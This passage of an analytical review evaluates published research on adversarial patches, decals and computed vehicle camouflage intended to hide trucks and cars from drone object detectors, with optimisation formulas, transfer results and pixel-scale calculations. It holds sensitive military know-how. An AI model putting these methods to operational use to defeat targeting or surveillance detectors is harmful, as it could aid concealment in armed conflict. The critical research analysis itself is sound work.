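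The patch was small in the drone's video, which was mostly 1,920 pixels wide. Assuming the lens had a horizontal field of view of 84 degrees, typical of a small camera drone, the patch was roughly 43 pixels wide at 100 feet and 11 at 400 feet. It would have reached 160 pixels only at about 26 feet (eight metres).

The usual remedy is to optimise a pattern over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. Hartnett and colleagues tried it on only one patch, over sizes from half to double the original, and saw no improvement. But half the original size is still 80 pixels, and on the assumptions above the printed patch was that large only within about 16 metres of the camera. The optimisation therefore did not cover the sizes at which the patch appeared in most of the drone's footage.

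The attack method was also an odd choice for hiding a vehicle, because it increases the detector's total error, and the easiest way to do that is apparently to create false boxes on the patch. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that attaching such a patch to the Jeep makes little practical sense for concealment, and say they did it to film the patch against many backgrounds. The Jeep test is good evidence that a patch made for one scale can fail completely at another, but weaker evidence about patches designed to suppress the box around the vehicle that carries them.

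Hartnett and colleagues also argue that a computed pattern is worth the trouble only if it works better than cheap alternatives such as ordinary camouflage or a decoy. They did not test any of these alternatives on the Jeep because they thought the patches had performed too badly for the comparison to matter.

### How much an attacker needs to know

RAND's separate experiment on attacker knowledge used no vehicles. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 pictures in ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. Each picture is only 32 pixels wide. The network labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then altered the pictures to fool it, pretending each time to have a different amount of information about the network:

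| What the attacker has | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The network itself (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training pictures and its design | 10% |
| Its training pictures only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10 percent, so even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. Complete knowledge of the network gave an attacker an advantage of only ten percentage points over no knowledge. These results fit poorly with one of the publication's main findings, that such attacks are hard to carry out partly because they require so much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues concede in an endnote that revealing details of the network gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this experiment.

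The experiment probably overstates the black-box attacker's strength. CIFAR-10 is very uniform, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may have let the attacker train a substitute very similar to the target. They tried to imitate a difference in training data by blurring the attacker's pictures, which weakened the attack by only two percentage points. Russian and Ukrainian collections of drone footage probably differ much more. The attacker could also change every pixel digitally, which nobody can do with paint. The network only had to label a small picture of a single object, whereas a drone's detector has to find a vehicle in a landscape.

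The toy experiment therefore shows that attacks can transfer between networks trained on similar pictures, but its percentages can't be applied to drones. Printed patches seem to transfer less well. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) review earlier work in which a patch that hid people from one version of the YOLO detector did not transfer well to the next.

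### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a nearly perfect pattern would not reliably hide a moving vehicle. If a pattern fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough for clever software to track it. No patch in the field test came close to this hypothetical 99 percent.

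According to an endnote, the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. The chance that the vehicle stays hidden for n frames is then 0.99 to the power of n, which is 37 percent for 100 frames and 5 percent for 300 frames (ten seconds).

But frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. Researchers at the Dutch defence institute TNO used only every fifteenth frame of similar video to train a detector, because neighbouring frames contained no new information (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, 2024). Failures can also cluster by vehicle. When Du and colleagues put patches on the roofs of parked cars, the detector's score fell by 79 percent for a blue car in the shade and by 25 percent for a white car in the sun.

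The result depends heavily on the assumption that frames are independent. Suppose instead that the pattern either works in all 30 frames of any given second or fails in all of them. It still works in 99 percent of frames, but the average gap between detections rises from 3.3 seconds to 100. A truck that a drone passes in ten seconds then has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden, up from 5 percent.

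Clustering also makes each failure more dangerous for the truck. If errors were independent, the chance of three detections in a row would be one in a million, and a tracker that requires three would take about nine hours on average to start a track. A tracker that accepts single detections would start sooner, but it would also start tracks on false alarms, and a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour would move 46 metres on average between detections. With clustered errors, a single bad second gives the tracker 30 detections in a row. RAND's figure thus exaggerates how often a 99 percent pattern would reveal a vehicle, but each lapse would be more useful to the drone than the figure implies.

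### Patches that worked on parked and moving cars

Du and colleagues, most of them at the University of Adelaide, reported success with physical patches the year before RAND published. They printed patches measuring 119 by 84 centimetres and put them on the roofs of three cars. They filmed at two sites, one from a tenth floor 40 metres up and the other from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights exceed the 100 feet (30 metres) at which RAND's patches lost their effect.

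The researchers had white-box access to the detector, a version of YOLO they had trained on overhead pictures of cars. They measured its objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object. On the street, the roof patches reduced the average score to between 20 and 34 percent of its original value, including when the cars were moving. In the car park, the score fell to 21 percent for the blue car, 51 percent for a grey one and 75 percent for the white one.

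Some of these reductions would not hide a car. Suppose the score starts at 0.90 and the detector reports anything above a confidence threshold of 0.50. A fall to 25 percent of the starting score leaves 0.23, and the detector misses the car. A fall to 75 percent leaves 0.68, so the detector still reports it.

Several differences from the Jeep test probably explain the better result. Du and colleagues told the computer to lower the highest objectness score in the picture, so their patches were designed to hide the car, not to create false boxes. They also optimised each patch on photographs of the place where they would use it, at roughly the size it would appear to the camera, while varying its angle, brightness and contrast. RAND's researchers had only pictures of other places at other scales. An army might be able to copy the Adelaide method for a vehicle parked at a known site, if it also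 knew how high the enemy's drones fly, but not for a truck on a 300-kilometre supply route, which passes too many different backgrounds.

Du and colleagues did not film cars with a plain or random sheet of paper on the roof, so their outdoor results include any effect of the paper itself. Their digital tests give some idea of its size. In the street pictures, random patterns lowered the score by 29 percent. The printed patches lowered it by 66 to 80 percent outdoors, and the computed pattern probably caused most of that drop. In the car park pictures, random patterns lowered the score by 51 percent, so paper alone could explain the weak result for the white car.

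The same team tried laying three printed strips on the ground around a car, which would spare the driver from modifying it. The strips worked better than the roof patch on screen but worse outdoors, where one car kept 75 percent of its original score.

Woo and Lee (2026) report the same reversal in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. But their paper should not count as independent confirmation, because it gives the same patch dimensions as Du and colleagues, and its range of physical results, 0.197 to 0.343, matches the earlier street figures to the third decimal place.

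### A decal limited by ink, panel and pixels

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera considered the practical problems of printing a patch before they designed one. They worked mainly in a simulated city, with a virtual camera 20 to 60 metres above ten vehicles. They used seven of these to design the decals and kept three for testing.

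Printers cannot reproduce every colour in a digital design, so they substitute others. Earlier researchers, including Du and colleagues, had steered their patterns towards a standard list of printable colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on their own printer, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average 46 percent less saturated than the specified ones. They then designed one decal using only the measured colours and another using an idealised set, keeping all 17 other recorded settings the same.

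Restricting the decal to real ink made it clearly more effective against three of six conventional segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture instead of drawing boxes. It made the decal slightly less effective against two of four detectors. The researchers found that neither the number of colours nor their saturation explained this.

A decal also has to fit on one flat surface, such as the roof of a cab or the bed of a pickup, without hanging over the edge or bridging a gap. Shrestha and colleagues used a square two metres wide.

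The camera then limits how much of the design survives. The researchers calculate how many cells of the pattern, called texels, fall across one pixel of the image:

texels per pixel = R × g / s

Here R is the number of texels across the decal, g is the ground sample distance in metres per pixel, and s is the width of the decal in metres. With 256 texels, 0.056 metres per pixel and a width of 2.0 metres, the result is 7.17, so each image pixel averages a block of about seven by seven texels. The decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image, and any finer detail is lost. The virtual camera has this resolution at a height of 40 metres. At 400 metres, the decal would be less than four pixels wide.

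### Comparing a computed decal with an ordinary one

Any large object on a roof can interfere slightly with detection, because it covers part of the vehicle and changes how it looks. Shrestha and colleagues therefore repeated every test with a control, an ordinary-looking decal of the same size that they had not optimised. The table shows how often each detector missed a vehicle that it had found without a decal.

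| Detector | Computed decal, printable colours | Ordinary decal, same size |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The computed decals beat the ordinary one by at most 2.6 percentage points across all detectors and both sets of colours. The researchers had designed the decals specifically against RetinaNet, but it still found about 95 percent of the vehicles, so white-box access hardly helped. Without the ordinary decal as a control, a reader might have credited the computation with the whole 5.3 percent for FCOS, when the ordinary decal achieved nearly as much.

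Segmentation models were more vulnerable. The printable decal defeated SegFormer-B0, one of the two models the researchers had designed it for, in 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for the ordinary decal and 8.2 percent for a plain grey square of the same size. The printable decal's advantage was therefore 12.6 percentage points over the ordinary decal but only 4.5 over the grey square.

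The effect on SegFormer-B0 also declined steeply with height. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal succeeded in 69 percent of cases between 19 and 30 metres, 18 percent between 30 and 40 metres, and 4 percent above 50 metres. RAND's patches had stopped working at about 30 metres too. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the cameras, patches and models were all different, but both results are consistent with a pattern failing when it covers too few pixels. Averaged over all heights, the decal's success rate also fell from 29 percent when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

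A decal is also much less effective when it has to work on more than one picture. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate pattern for each of 24 pictures and tested it on that picture. With no restrictions on colour, these patterns erased 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single unrestricted pattern, designed to work on all vehicles and from all heights, erased 6.5 percent on the same pictures. Striking illustrations of patch attacks may therefore show a pattern made only for the picture in which it appears.

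### A physical trial with model cars

Shrestha and colleagues then printed their decal at a reduced size and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small model photographed from nearby fills as many pixels as a real vehicle farther away, so they could convert each camera distance into an equivalent height. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. In 21 pairs the equivalent height fell within the simulated range, and the detector found the vehicle in all 21 despite the decal.

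The decal failed in all 21 physical attempts. If its true success rate were 0.133, a run of 21 failures would have a 5 percent chance, so the researchers report 0.133 as an upper bound with 95 percent confidence. In simulation, with the camera nearly overhead, they had measured a rate of 0.121, which is below that bound. The trial therefore detected no transfer to the physical world but could not rule out the simulated rate.

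The bound may be too tight because it assumes the 21 pairs are independent. They came from only seven camera positions, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers treat repeated views of one vehicle as related. If only the seven positions were independent, the same calculation would give a bound of 0.35.

The decal succeeded once, in a photograph simulating a height of less than 19 metres, where the detector's score dropped from 0.57 to 0.36. The researchers left this photograph out of the calculation because the height was below the simulated range. They also caution that photographs of scale models taken indoors and on a driveway cannot show what would happen to a full-size vehicle seen from a real drone.

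### How wide a stripe must be at 400 metres

The same geometry applies to brushes and paint. For a camera looking squarely at a surface, ground sample distance, the width of surface covered by one pixel, is the distance divided by the focal length in pixels, which is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. The virtual camera in the decal study produces a picture 1,280 pixels wide. With an assumed horizontal field of view of 84 degrees, its focal length is 640 / tan 42°, or about 711 pixels. At 400 metres, one pixel covers 400 / 711 = 0.56 metres.

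A stripe must be two pixels wide to be sure of filling at least one whole pixel and keeping its colour, because a one-pixel stripe usually straddles two pixels and blends with the colours beside it in both. At 400 metres, the stripe would have to be about 1.1 metres wide. If the software first shrinks the picture to 640 pixels across, the required width doubles.

| Distance | Length of an 8-metre truck in the full picture | Stripe width needed, full picture | Stripe width needed, picture shrunk to 640 pixels |
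|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 14 pixels | 1.13 m | 2.25 m |
| 200 m | 28 pixels | 0.56 m | 1.13 m |
| 100 m | 57 pixels | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| 50 m | 114 pixels | 0.14 m | 0.28 m |

These widths are minimums, because vibration, video compression and an oblique view all blur the stripes further. The sharper camera assumed earlier for the Hornet would reduce the minimum to 48 centimetres at 400 metres. Even then, only about 16 stripes would fit along the side of the truck, and a computed pattern with fine detail would blur.

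### Distance for an aircraft and for a closing drone

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), a TNO team pasted patches into overhead pictures of aircraft. Patches that were small compared with the plane could hide all of it from a detector, while random-noise patches of similar size had much less effect. The team left tests of printed patches for later. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it also found that the patches were less effective when seen from farther away.

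Van Lier and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They used video of nine types of military and civilian vehicles driving in circles, so the camera saw each one from every side. They computed a faint pattern from pictures taken at 1,500 metres and tested it at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. In daytime infrared video, the pattern lowered the detector's average score from 55 to 7 mAP, and its effect weakened only a little with distance. Randomly shuffling the pattern's pixels removed most of the effect. A pattern computed from two vehicle types also worked on the other seven.

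However, the researchers added this pattern digitally to the whole picture instead of putting it on the vehicles. An enemy could do that only by breaking into the camera or its video stream. The pattern therefore stayed the same size in pixels whether the vehicle was one kilometre away or four. This suggests that printed patches fail partly because they shrink in the image along with the vehicle, and that distance alone does not make a vehicle hard to hide from a detector. Even the digital pattern's effect depended on the type of camera. The one computed for daytime infrared video lowered the score by 97 percent there but by only 29 percent in visible light.

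In dismissing patches on vehicles, Zhang and colleagues compare their test with an aircraft at 25,000 feet watching a target 250 kilometres away, and conclude that a patch might have to be as large as a football field. They do not show how they arrived at that size, which would depend heavily on the aircraft's lens. But their basic objection is sound, because a surveillance aircraft can stay so far away that its camera cannot resolve any pattern small enough to fit on a vehicle.

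An attack drone has to close in on its target. RAND's four-foot patches had some effect up to about 100 feet, so with a similar camera a pattern would have to be about 4 percent as wide as its distance from the drone. That means 16 metres at a distance of 400 metres and 8 metres, the length of a truck, at 200. A drone following a road might see the truck from the front or back, where it is only 2.5 metres wide and would reach 4 percent at about 60 metres. A pattern that covers most of the vehicle could therefore become visible in time to affect the detector.

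But a Hornet at cruising speed covers 200 metres in six or seven seconds and 60 metres in about two. It usually acquires its targets earlier, at 300 to 500 metres, so the pattern could help only a truck that the software had not already recognised from farther away.

As a drone flies closer, the truck also looks steadily larger in the picture, and RAND's digital patches failed after a change in scale of about 10 percent. A drone needs only about 0.4 seconds to close from 112 metres to 100, which changes the truck's apparent size by about that much, so a pattern as sensitive to scale as RAND's would work only for a moment. To protect a truck during an approach from a few hundred metres to a few dozen, a pattern would have to work across a tenfold range of apparent sizes, and none of the printed patches in these tests did.

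## Vehicle paint designed by computer to work from every angle

A full-surface pattern covers the whole vehicle, so part of it faces the camera from any direction, while a patch on a truck's roof is useless against a drone that sees the truck from the side. The pattern also fills far more pixels than a poster or a decal. In simulation, the best of these patterns cut a detector's accuracy on a truck almost to zero. But the physical tests have used scale models, and mostly public detectors rather than ones trained on combat video.

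### How researchers compute the pattern

The designer starts with a 3D model of the vehicle, a mesh of small triangles. A flat image, the texture, wraps around the mesh, and the program changes its pixels. In *TACO*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) used a model of the M923 army truck with 24,784 triangles. They changed only the bodywork and tarpaulin, which armies normally paint, and left the wheels, bumper and exhaust stacks as they were. The bodywork and tarpaulin contain 5 percent of the triangles but make up about 80 percent of the visible surface.

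A renderer then turns the mesh and texture into a picture of the truck from a chosen camera position. To improve the pattern, the program needs the gradient, which is how much a small change in each texture pixel would change the detector's score. Ordinary renderers cannot supply it, partly because a pixel at the truck's edge jumps from truck to background. Differentiable renderers replace these jumps with gradual transitions, so the program can trace a change in the score back through the picture to the texture.

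The program pastes the rendered truck into a background, repeats this for many camera positions, and adjusts the texture slightly after each batch of pictures. Dimitriu and colleagues used 1,000 views at each of 25 places in a simulated landscape, from distances of 5 to 35 metres. They computed the pattern with the views from 18 places and kept the other seven for testing.

### What the program minimises

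Apart from differences in detail, the program looks for the texture T that makes this total as small as possible:

average over c of A(T, c) + β × S(T) + γ × C(T)

Here c is one set of viewing conditions, such as a camera angle, distance and type of light. A measures how well the detector still finds the vehicle, S measures how rough the pattern is, and C measures how far its colours are from an allowed set. The weights β and γ determine how much smoothness and colour matter compared with fooling the detector.

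*ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) calculates the attack term A as −ln(1 − s), where s is the highest score among the boxes that closely overlap the vehicle. A score of 0.9 gives 2.30, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 0.11, so the program concentrates on confident detections. Boxes of every class count, because a detector that labels a car as a boat has still detected an object there.

When Dimitriu and colleagues counted only boxes that matched the whole truck, the program produced patterns that hid the truck but caused the detector to report apples and suitcases on its side. They solved this by also counting small boxes that lay mostly inside the truck's outline.

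This averaging over c is called expectation over transformation, and RAND's researchers tried it on one patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that darkening part of a door lowers the score by 0.03 when the camera is beside the truck and raises it by 0.01 when the camera is above. If both views are equally common, the score drops by 0.01 on average, so the program darkens that part of the door even though the result from above is slightly worse.

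The smoothness term S adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the texture. Without it, the program tends to produce fine noise that a real camera blurs away. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a pattern pushed a detector's confidence below 50 percent. When they removed the smoothness term, that rate fell from 82 to 68 percent for convolutional networks they had not used to design the pattern. But when Dimitriu and colleagues gave smoothness the highest weight they tried, their pattern turned almost plain black and lost most of its effect.

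The colour term C measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour on a list. The list can hold colours that a printer can reproduce, but Suryanto and colleagues used the main colours of the background to make the car less conspicuous to people as well. Adding the colour term made the pattern less effective against the detector. Average precision for the single class "car" was 93 percent for a bare car, 20 percent with a pattern computed without the colour term and 28 percent with a pattern computed with it.

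### From CAMOU to FCA

The earliest methods had no differentiable renderer. CAMOU, which Yang Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, was the first physical vehicle camouflage of this kind, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). It used a second neural network that learned to imitate the simulator and the detector together. CAMOU alternated between training this network on new patterns and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted detection score. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), Wu, Ning and colleagues instead searched among trial patterns without gradients and repeated the best one across the car.

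Neither method had much advantage over ordinary camouflage when Suryanto and colleagues later compared them in simulation. The YOLOv3 detector's average precision was 91 percent for a bare car, 60 percent for one in a simple camouflage pattern, 59 percent for CAMOU and 58 percent for Wu and colleagues' pattern.

Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA), published in 2022, used a differentiable renderer to design a pattern for the car's full surface. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, explains that full coverage was meant to help when something hides part of the car or the camera is far away. But the renderer could not reproduce reflections and complex shadows. Suryanto and colleagues found that the detector's average precision was 52 percent in FCA's own rendering but 92 percent when they moved the same pattern to a realistic game engine, close to the 99.6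 percent for a bare car. Light reflecting off the simulated metallic paint had hidden most of the pattern. Matt military paint would probably cause less trouble, though a wet truck might have the same problem.

### ACTIVE and the value of an ordinary camouflage pattern

Suryanto and colleagues, two of whom work at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, made two main changes in ACTIVE. They trained a neural network to imitate the game engine's light and shadows, so that they could compute the gradient from more realistic pictures. They also projected the pattern onto the car from three directions instead of fitting it to one car's texture map, which let them compute a single pattern for five types of car and test it on five others.

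They tested 15 models in all. The table gives the average precision, in percent, of six detectors in simulated scenes they had not used to compute the pattern. They designed the pattern against YOLOv3 only.

| Detector | Bare car | Simple camouflage | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86 | 61 | 23 |
| YOLOv7 | 93 | 70 | 42 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83 | 56 | 30 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 83 | 64 | 42 |
| Deformable DETR | 84 | 50 | 15 |
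| PVT | 89 | 67 | 52 |

The ACTIVE pattern worked against all five detectors that were not used to design it. However, simple camouflage, which required no computation, lowered each detector's score by about half as much. On YOLOv7, for example, ACTIVE lowered the score by 51 points and simple camouflage by 23.

### TACO and the army truck

TACO is closer to the military problem because it uses an army truck and a newer detector, YOLOv8. To make the lighting more realistic, Dimitriu and colleagues rendered the truck in plain grey to record where light and shadow fall. They then used a neural network to transfer this light and shadow to the patterned truck.

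In scenes not used to compute the pattern, YOLOv8 detected the bare truck in 75 percent of images and the patterned truck in 1 percent. The pattern transferred best to detectors of the same family. YOLOv3 detected the patterned truck in 4 percent of images and YOLOv5 in 14 percent, compared with 32 percent for DETR, 36 percent for Faster R-CNN and 55 percent for FCOS. The YOLO versions in the test all had the same updated output stage, which probably helped the pattern transfer between them.

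At a detection rate of 1 percent, YOLOv8 would find the truck in two to four of the 225 to 450 frames of a Hornet's approach. Faster R-CNN, at its higher rate, would find the truck in 80 to 160.

An ordinary military camouflage pattern did not help the truck the way it had helped Suryanto and colleagues' cars. It raised YOLOv8's average precision from 73 to 81 percent and changed the other detectors' results by only a few points, possibly because public training pictures include camouflaged army trucks but few camouflaged cars. If so, ordinary camouflage would help even less against a detector trained on military vehicles, because its training pictures would include far more of it.

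Dimitriu and colleagues tested the pattern only in simulation, on one type of truck, and did not simulate bad weather or darkness. They acknowledge that a pattern may stop working when developers retrain the detector.

### R-PGA and the views where patterns fail

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-built 3D model with one made from photographs. It used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small fuzzy ellipsoids and adjusts them until the rendered views match the photographs. In the technique's usual form, each ellipsoid can have a different colour from each direction. This helps show reflections, but it also allowed the program to compute a different pattern for each viewpoint, which no paint could reproduce.

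R-PGA therefore stores the surface's own colour separately from its roughness, metallic shine and the light falling on it. The program changes only the colour, which stays the same from every angle. It can also relight the car during the optimisation, to simulate dusk for example, and a second model adjusts the background to match.

The other change is to the average used in expectation over transformation. A pattern that works from nine directions and fails from the tenth has a good average, but a drone following a road may see a truck mainly from the tenth. Lou and colleagues mapped the results of three earlier methods and found that all three failed over similar ranges of viewing angles, which they attribute to the car's shape and its unpatterned parts.

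R-PGA keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and light, and trains on the difficult ones more often. The chance of choosing a combination with score s is proportional to e^s, so one with a score of 3 comes up about seven times as often as one with a score of 1. Averaged over six detectors, this step lowered average precision from 9.7 to 6.8 percent.

Liu and colleagues found that most earlier patterns worked best at the front, rear and roof of a car and worst when the camera was level with its side. Such patterns might help a truck attacked by a drone that follows the road, since the drone would mostly see the front or rear and part of the roof. But a truck's side also has more exposed wheels and other unpainted parts than a car's, so a drone approaching across a field could have an easier target.

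In simulation, R-PGA lowered the average precision of the detector it targeted, YOLOv3, from 53 to 2 percent. Even without the camouflage, the score was low, probably because the test included fog, darkness and views from straight above. On five detectors not used to design the pattern, scores fell from 57–74 percent to 2–25 percent.

Larger models were much less affected. Lou and colleagues tested DINO and GLIP, which they call vision foundation models. DINO's score fell only from 90 to 74 percent and GLIP's from 94 to 67 percent. A small computer on a cheap drone may not be able to run such a model, but a ground station that receives the video could.

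### Physical tests on model cars

Lou and colleagues also printed several patterns on stickers and put them on a 1:24 model of an Audi. They took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern and ran them through YOLOv3. The table gives average precision in percent. GCAC comes from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), and RAUCA-E2E comes from *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024).

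| Pattern | Simulation | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 |
| ACTIVE | 19 | 33 |
| GCAC | 12 | 56 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11 | 35 |
| R-PGA | 2 | 28 |

Every pattern did worse on the model car than in simulation, though the score for the bare car shows that the photographs were also easier for the detector. GCAC beat ACTIVE in simulation but was much less effective than ACTIVE on the model, and much of that difference came from the lighting. In normal light, GCAC lowered the detector's score to 23 percent, but in low light the detector still scored 82 percent. Simulation results therefore do not reliably predict which pattern will work best once printed.

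Other groups also used scale models instead of full-size vehicles. Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Teslas at 1:10 scale and wrapped one in the ACTIVE pattern. YOLOv3 scored 91 percent on the unwrapped car and 9 percent on the wrapped one. YOLOv7, which they had not designed the pattern against, scored 95 and 49 percent. The researchers did not test a car in simple camouflage, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the computed pattern. Liu and colleagues' success rate was about ten percentage points lower on a 1:18 model than in simulation.

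The tests on model cars also covered only very short distances. Lou and colleagues photographed theirs from 20 to 50 centimetres, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a real car with the same camera. Zhou and colleagues photographed 1:12 models from 5 and 10 centimetres, equivalent to about a metre. The simulations extended only a little farther, to 20 metres for R-PGA, 35 for TACO and 40 for Liu and colleagues. A Hornet picks up its target at 300 to 500 metres. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide taken through an 84-degree lens, an eight-metre truck is about 160 pixels long at 35 metres but only 14 at 400. The published results may therefore apply only to about the last second of an attack, when the drone has usually already locked on.

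A designer could include longer distances in the optimisation. The pattern would then need large, simple shapes to remain visible, and there is no published evidence that these would work as well.

### A detector the designer has never seen

A pattern computed against one detector often relies on peculiarities of that detector. Computing it against several can reduce this problem, but their gradients can conflict. For example, one network's score might fall when a door becomes darker and another's when it becomes lighter, so adding the two gradients cancels most of the change.

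Liu and colleagues measured how similar these gradients were across a pool of detectors and chose four whose gradients differed strongly. They then divided the texture into small squares and adjusted the conflicting gradients in each square separately, so that no single detector dominated. Two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, made a poor pair because they provided nearly the same information. Four different detectors worked better than two, but a fifth added little.

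The resulting pattern succeeded in about 80 percent of simulated images against detectors that the group had not used to compute it. However, these detectors came from the same pool as the four it had used. Because the selection method picked the most unusual detectors, those left for testing probably resembled at least one of the four, but an enemy's detector might not resemble any of them.

The detectors' training pictures are a bigger uncertainty. Dimitriu and colleagues used six detectors already trained on MS COCO, and so did Lou and colleagues for their six main detectors. Their unseen detectors therefore differed from the target detector in design but not in training data. A Ukrainian or Russian detector would probably differ in both.

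A Norwegian study, *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020), also varied the training pictures. The researchers, mainly from FFI, the Norwegian defence research establishment, trained some classifiers on 93,000 photographs of military and civilian ships and others on 3,600 photographs of frigates and cruise ships. Another network, the generator, then learned to draw a greyscale pattern on part of a frigate so that a classifier would label the ship civilian.

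The researchers tested the patterns by adding them digitally to six photographs of frigates. The pattern designed against an 18-layer classifier trained on the small collection fooled that classifier in five of the six photographs. It fooled a 34-layer classifier trained on the same collection in only one. It fooled none of the three classifiers trained on the large collection, including one with the same 18-layer design as the target. In this test, knowing a classifier's design did not help when its training pictures were different.

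The evidence is thin, because there were only six photographs and Løkken and colleagues call some of their other results inconclusive. A pattern designed against the large collection fooled one classifier trained on the small one, in one photograph out of six. The network also only had to choose between two labels, not find the ship. But the study directly tested a change of training data, which removed nearly all of the effect. Suryanto and colleagues got a different result when they tested ACTIVE on two versions of a segmentation model, each trained on a different public collection. The share of car pixels labelled correctly fell from 91 to 17 percent in one version and from 90 to 23 percent in the other.

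Løkken and colleagues also computed a pattern against four classifiers at once, with the more modest aim of making their classifications uncertain. Each of the four labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian. The researchers did not test this pattern on a fifth classifier, so the result does not show that it would disturb a network it was not computed against.

### Changing the vehicle's shape instead of its paint

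A crew can also change a vehicle's outline. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues compared this with paint in their simulated overhead pictures of cars. Their program pushed points on the car's surface outward by up to a set fraction of the car's width, keeping the left and right sides symmetrical. The table shows how many percentage points average precision fell in the simple renderer they used to compute the changes and in a more realistic one.

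| Change to the car | Simple renderer | Realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks in five colours | 1 | 18 |
| Computed blocks in five colours | 10 | 49 |
| Computed pattern with no restrictions | 51 | 63 |
| Shape alone, up to 40% of the width | 53 | 72 |
| Computed blocks and shape, up to 20% of the width | 38 | 71 |

In the realistic pictures, changing the shape alone worked better than any paint. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues nevertheless describe shape as less effective than unrestricted paint. Their ranking holds on their other measure, the share of vehicles that disappear, but only in the simple renderer. In the realistic renderer, shape scored 79 percent on that measure and paint scored 70 percent.

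On a car 1.8 metres wide, the permitted bulge of 40 percent of the width is 72 centimetres, which would make the car hard to build and drive. Combining shape changes with five-colour blocks had nearly the same effect with half the permitted bulge. On a truck 2.5 metres wide, 20 percent would be half a metre, which a crew could perhaps achieve with a frame under the tarpaulin. The study did not test trucks or rough additions of this kind, and its program computed exactly where each bulge should go.

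### Mud, baggage and repainting

A real combat vehicle gets dirtier than a rendered one. In earlier work, Løkken and colleagues had found that their ship patterns withstood added noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution. By analogy, scattered splashes of mud might weaken a pattern less than an even layer of dust. For example, if the light parts of a pattern reflect 60 percent of the light and the dark parts 10 percent, they differ by 50 percentage points. If dust that reflects 30 percent then covers 60 percent of the surface evenly, the light parts reflect 42 percent and the dark parts 22 percent, which reduces the difference to 20 points but leaves the pattern plainly visible.

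Fading would have a similar effect. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found that unrestricted patterns tended towards the most saturated colours a screen can show. Ordinary paint may not match these colours even when new, and sun and wear would dull it further.

Mud or baggage can also cover a part of the pattern that the attack depends on. Liu and colleagues warn that the program often concentrates a pattern's effect in a few small areas, and that the attack fails if something covers them. They therefore hid random blocks of the texture during optimisation, which forced the program to spread the effect over the whole car. This raised success rates by six or seven percentage points. Their test scenes varied light, distance and angle but not dirt or baggage, so the figure does not show how well the pattern would work when partly covered.

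Fuel cans, spare wheels and rolled nets also change a vehicle's outline, and Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' results suggest that this can itself reduce detection. A heavily loaded truck might therefore be no easier to find, even with part of its painted pattern covered. But it could be easier to find if the detector was trained on combat video, which probably includes many loaded trucks.

The simulated vehicles are rigid, but a real tank's turret turns, and a truck's doors open and its tarpaulin sags and flaps. These movements would most disrupt a pattern that depends on the exact position of each shape. Repeating patterns such as ACTIVE's should be less affected, because Suryanto and colleagues shifted and rescaled the pattern at random while computing it. Liu and colleagues applied a pattern computed for an SUV to a sports car and a minibus, and show examples in which it still worked.

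None of these studies measured how long it takes to paint a real vehicle. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues estimate that wrapping a car in printed vinyl costs $2,000 or more, and they consider patterns that also cover the windows to be suitable only for parked vehicles. Their cheapest design uses five colours in squares about 15 centimetres wide, which a crew could paint by hand or apply as stickers. A large truck with 70 square metres of surface would need about 3,100 squares. At ten seconds per square, one person would need nearly nine hours, not counting preparation and drying.

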